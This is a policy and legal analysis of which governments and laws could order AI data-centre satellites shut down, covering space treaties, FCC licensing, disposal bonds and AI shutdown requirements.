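The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 gives countries three kinds of responsibility for a satellite. Under Article VIII, the country that registered it keeps jurisdiction and control over it in space. Under Article VI, countries answer for what their companies do there, and the "appropriate" country has to authorise and continually supervise each company. Under Article VII, the launching states are liable for damage the satellite causes to other countries. A launching state is any country that launched the satellite, arranged the launch, or provided the territory or launch site. After Cosmos 954 scattered radioactive debris over Canada, the Soviet Union paid 3 million Canadian dollars.

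For Starmind, all these responsibilities should belong to the United States, since an American company plans to launch the satellites under American licences. But the government would still need a domestic law allowing it to order a shutdown.

The FCC's authority over satellites comes from its authority over radio. In *Mitigation of Orbital Debris in the New Space Age* (2020), the FCC justified its debris rules partly by noting that operators control spacecraft by radio, so licensing the radio link is directly connected to what the spacecraft does. This argument is weaker for satellites that take most of their commands by laser, and weaker still for the computing they do. *FCC Approves Elon Musk's One Million Orbital Data Centers* reports that when the FCC approved Starmind, it said that effects on the environment and astronomy were outside its jurisdiction.

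The FCC could revoke SpaceX's licence, but this would take away the backup command link without stopping any processors. The president can close radio stations in a war or national emergency, but this has the same drawback. A licence condition requiring SpaceX to cut the payload's power when ordered would be more useful, although SpaceX might argue that the FCC has no authority to impose one. The FCC will have a chance to try imposing this condition when SpaceX applies to use the orbits above 600 km.

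A judge with jurisdiction over the company can order its staff to send the satellite the shutdown command, and can fine or jail them if they refuse. But someone first has to bring a case and show that the company is breaking a law or harming them, which could take days even for an emergency order.

The United States has never settled which agency should supervise new kinds of space activity. In August 2025, President Trump told the Commerce Department to propose a way to authorise activities that existing rules don't clearly cover. Running AI models in orbit may be one of them, since the FCC licenses only the radio links.

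### One satellite and three countries

Suppose an American company launches a data-centre satellite from Florida, and the United States registers it. A British company later buys the satellite, controls it from England, and rents its processors to a customer in Brazil, who uses them to break into hospital computers.

Brazil can arrest the customer and order an end to the job. If the customer cooperates, this may be the quickest solution, but Brazil has no authority over the satellite itself.

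Britain is in the strongest position because it supervises the company and its police can enter the control room. The Outer Space Act 1986 lets a minister order a British operator to stop an activity or dispose of a satellite if the operator has no licence or has broken the terms of its licence. The Space Industry Act 2018, which covers satellites controlled from Britain, contains similar powers. Because these powers cover space activities in general, they could apply to a payload as well as a radio.

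The United States still has jurisdiction over the satellite. It can't simply pass the registration to Britain, because only a launching state can register a satellite. But an American order is hard to enforce against a company with no staff or property in the country. The government could make American ground stations and laser networks block the satellite's traffic, which would isolate it but not shut it down. The government would have had more influence before the sale, because the FCC must approve a licence transfer in advance and could have required a shutdown agreement.

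The Outer Space Treaty has no rule for whose order prevails if one country wants the satellite off and another wants it on. The Netherlands faced part of this problem when the Dutch company New Skies took over satellites from Intelsat. In 2003 the Dutch government told the United Nations that it was responsible for the satellites and had jurisdiction over them, even though it was not a launching state. A customer's government would be wise to find out who can give orders to the operator before anything goes wrong.

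### What a failed disposal has cost

The FCC first penalised a company over space debris in October 2023. DISH, an American satellite television company, had promised to move its EchoStar-7 satellite at least 300 km above geostationary orbit at the end of its life. In 2022, DISH told the FCC that the satellite was low on fuel, and the satellite reached only 122 km above that orbit, according to a United States presentation to the UN. DISH admitted liability, agreed to follow a compliance plan and paid $150,000 (FCC, 2023).

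The penalty equaled about five minutes of DISH's 2022 revenue, which was nearly $17 billion. A company could easily earn more than that by keeping an old satellite in service for a few more weeks, although the admission and the compliance plan are also burdens. The operator of a small satellite called HSAT-1 paid $100,000 in another settlement. The FCC was tougher on Swarm Technologies, a start-up that paid $900,000 after launching four tiny satellites without permission in January 2018.

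All three cases ended in settlements, so no court had to decide how far the FCC's authority over debris goes. The Space Review observes that debris isn't directly part of the agency's core authority over radio. A penalty for failing to switch off a payload would be even further from that core authority.

### Bonds for disposal

In 2020, the FCC asked for comments on requiring satellite operators to post bonds that they would forfeit if they didn't dispose of their satellites. A bond is a promise by an insurer or similar company to pay a set sum if the operator fails to do something. According to the Secure World Foundation, an American organisation that works on space sustainability, the idea was already in the first draft of that year's debris rules. The FCC asked for comments again in May 2024, according to the law firm Wiley's *FCC’s Space Bureau Seeks to Refresh the Record on Orbital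 Debris Mitigation* (2024).

The rulebook that the FCC adopted in July 2026 does include a bond, but its purpose is to make companies launch the satellites they have reserved frequencies for. The amount is

B = $10 million × (1 − D / 0.9A)

where A is the number of satellites the FCC has authorised and D is the number the company has deployed. A company with a licence for a million satellites would start with a $10 million bond. After launching 100,000, it would need one for $8.9 million, and after 900,000 it would need none. The bond therefore shrinks as the number of satellites that will need disposal grows.

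Starmind doesn't have even this bond. The bond applies only to companies that join a "processing round", in which the FCC considers competing applications together and gives the winners some protection from later arrivals. Glenn Canales of Satellite Insights explains that SpaceX needs no bond because its licence is outside any round. Canales used to work for Viasat, which opposed the licence, but the FCC's published rules support his reading.

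The main argument for a disposal bond is that it charges operators for failures that mostly harm other people. Suppose an operator forfeits $1 million for each satellite it strands. If 0.7% of its satellites fail, roughly the rate estimated for Starlink, the bond costs it an average of $7,000 per satellite. That is very little compared with the roughly $3 million needed to launch a two-tonne satellite. If nearly a third fail, as in Iridium's first generation, the average rises to more than $300,000. An operator with that failure rate would have a good reason to buy better parts or retire satellites earlier.

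A bond also pays out if the operator has run out of money. Iridium went bankrupt in August 1999, and Motorola, its largest shareholder, was preparing to bring down the whole constellation when investors bought it in late 2000. If nobody had paid the controllers, dozens of working satellites could have been left with no one to command them.

The main difficulty with bonds is their size. Covering every satellite in a fleet of a million at $1 million each would take a bond of $1 trillion, which no insurer could provide. A bond for the first 10,000 failures would be $10 billion, about 0.3% of the cost of launching the fleet at today's prices. SpaceX may be able to afford that, but a start-up with three satellites might not find an insurer willing to guarantee a disposal ten years away. Companies could also move to countries that didn't require bonds.

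A disposal bond of $1 million per failure would work as an incentive but wouldn't pay for removing a satellite. Astroscale's contract to remove one rocket stage is worth about $80 million. Money from the FCC's existing bonds also goes to the US Treasury. To keep a bankrupt operator's satellites under control, a disposal bond would have to pay for staff and ground stations instead.

On balance, a pooled bond seems worthwhile for very large fleets in high orbits, because failed satellites stay up longest there and the operators can afford it. The bond wouldn't help with a satellite that wouldn't stop computing, unless regulators also made part of it depend on successful shutdown drills.

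### What AI laws require

California came close to requiring AI companies to be able to shut down their models. SB 1047, which the state legislature passed in August 2024, would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly, which meant stopping the training and every copy of the model under its control. The definition didn't depend on where the computers were, so it would have covered copies running on rented satellites.

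The bill also required companies running large computing clusters to be able to shut down what their customers were doing. A cluster counted if it could perform 10²⁰ operations a second and its machines were linked at more than 100 gigabits a second. A satellite with 100 processors like the H100 can perform about 10¹⁷, so reaching the threshold would take around 1,000 satellites, linked by lasers that meet the speed requirement. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that it singled out the largest models regardless of how people used them.

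SB 53, which California adopted a year later, does not require developers to be able to shut down their models. It requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents, which include losing control of a model if somebody is hurt. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar. If a developer couldn't stop a dangerous model running on a satellite, it might have to report the problem under these laws, but it would not have broken them merely by lacking an off-switch.

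Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people overseeing a high-risk AI system, such as one used in hiring or border control, be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or something similar that brings it to a safe halt. The Act also covers companies outside the EU if people use their systems' output there, so a company can't avoid the requirement by moving its processors to orbit. But it could probably comply by ending the user's session in software, without cutting power to anything. The Act has no rule for cases where the button is on the ground and the satellite is out of contact.

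The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, and the European Commission can order them to withdraw a model from the market. Withdrawing a model keeps customers from using it, but doesn't necessarily stop a copy that is already running.

In the US Congress, the Chip Security Act covers locating exported chips but not turning them off. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would have the Energy Department test advanced models for dangers such as loss of control. Neither bill would require an operator to be able to shut down AI hardware in orbit.

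### Is there a legal vacuum?

Vishal Sharma, a specialist in data privacy and cyber law, argues in the JURIST article *Orbital data centers and the legal vacuum threatening AI governance* (2026) that AI systems in orbit will be beyond the reach of courts and regulators. Sharma calls them "Legal Ghost Ships" that governments can't easily shut down, sanction or inspect, and asks which regulator could issue a warrant after a data breach 500 km above Earth.

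For an American operator, the answer is fairly clear. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American courts can demand data that an American company controls, wherever the company stores it. European privacy law also applies to companies that serve people in Europe, wherever their servers are. Sharma accepts that the United States keeps jurisdiction over SpaceX's hardware, so a government does have authority over the satellites. Sharma also reads Article VI as requiring the launching state to supervise, but the treaty gives that duty to the "appropriate" state. The mistake makes no difference for Starmind, but in the example above it would assign the duty to the United States instead of Britain.

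Sharma's argument is stronger for other countries. A country whose hospitals or banks depend on an American orbital data centre can fine the operator's local subsidiary or block its service, but it can't order the satellite off or seize it. With data centres on the ground, it could require companies to keep important computers within its borders. It can't do the same in orbit unless it registers its own satellites, because no country can claim territory in space.

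To deal with the inspection problem, Sharma wants international law to require the hardware to include monitoring software that sends regulators cryptographic proof of what the computer is doing. Without waiting for a new treaty, a government could require something simpler, such as a sealed meter on the payload's power line, as a condition of its licence.
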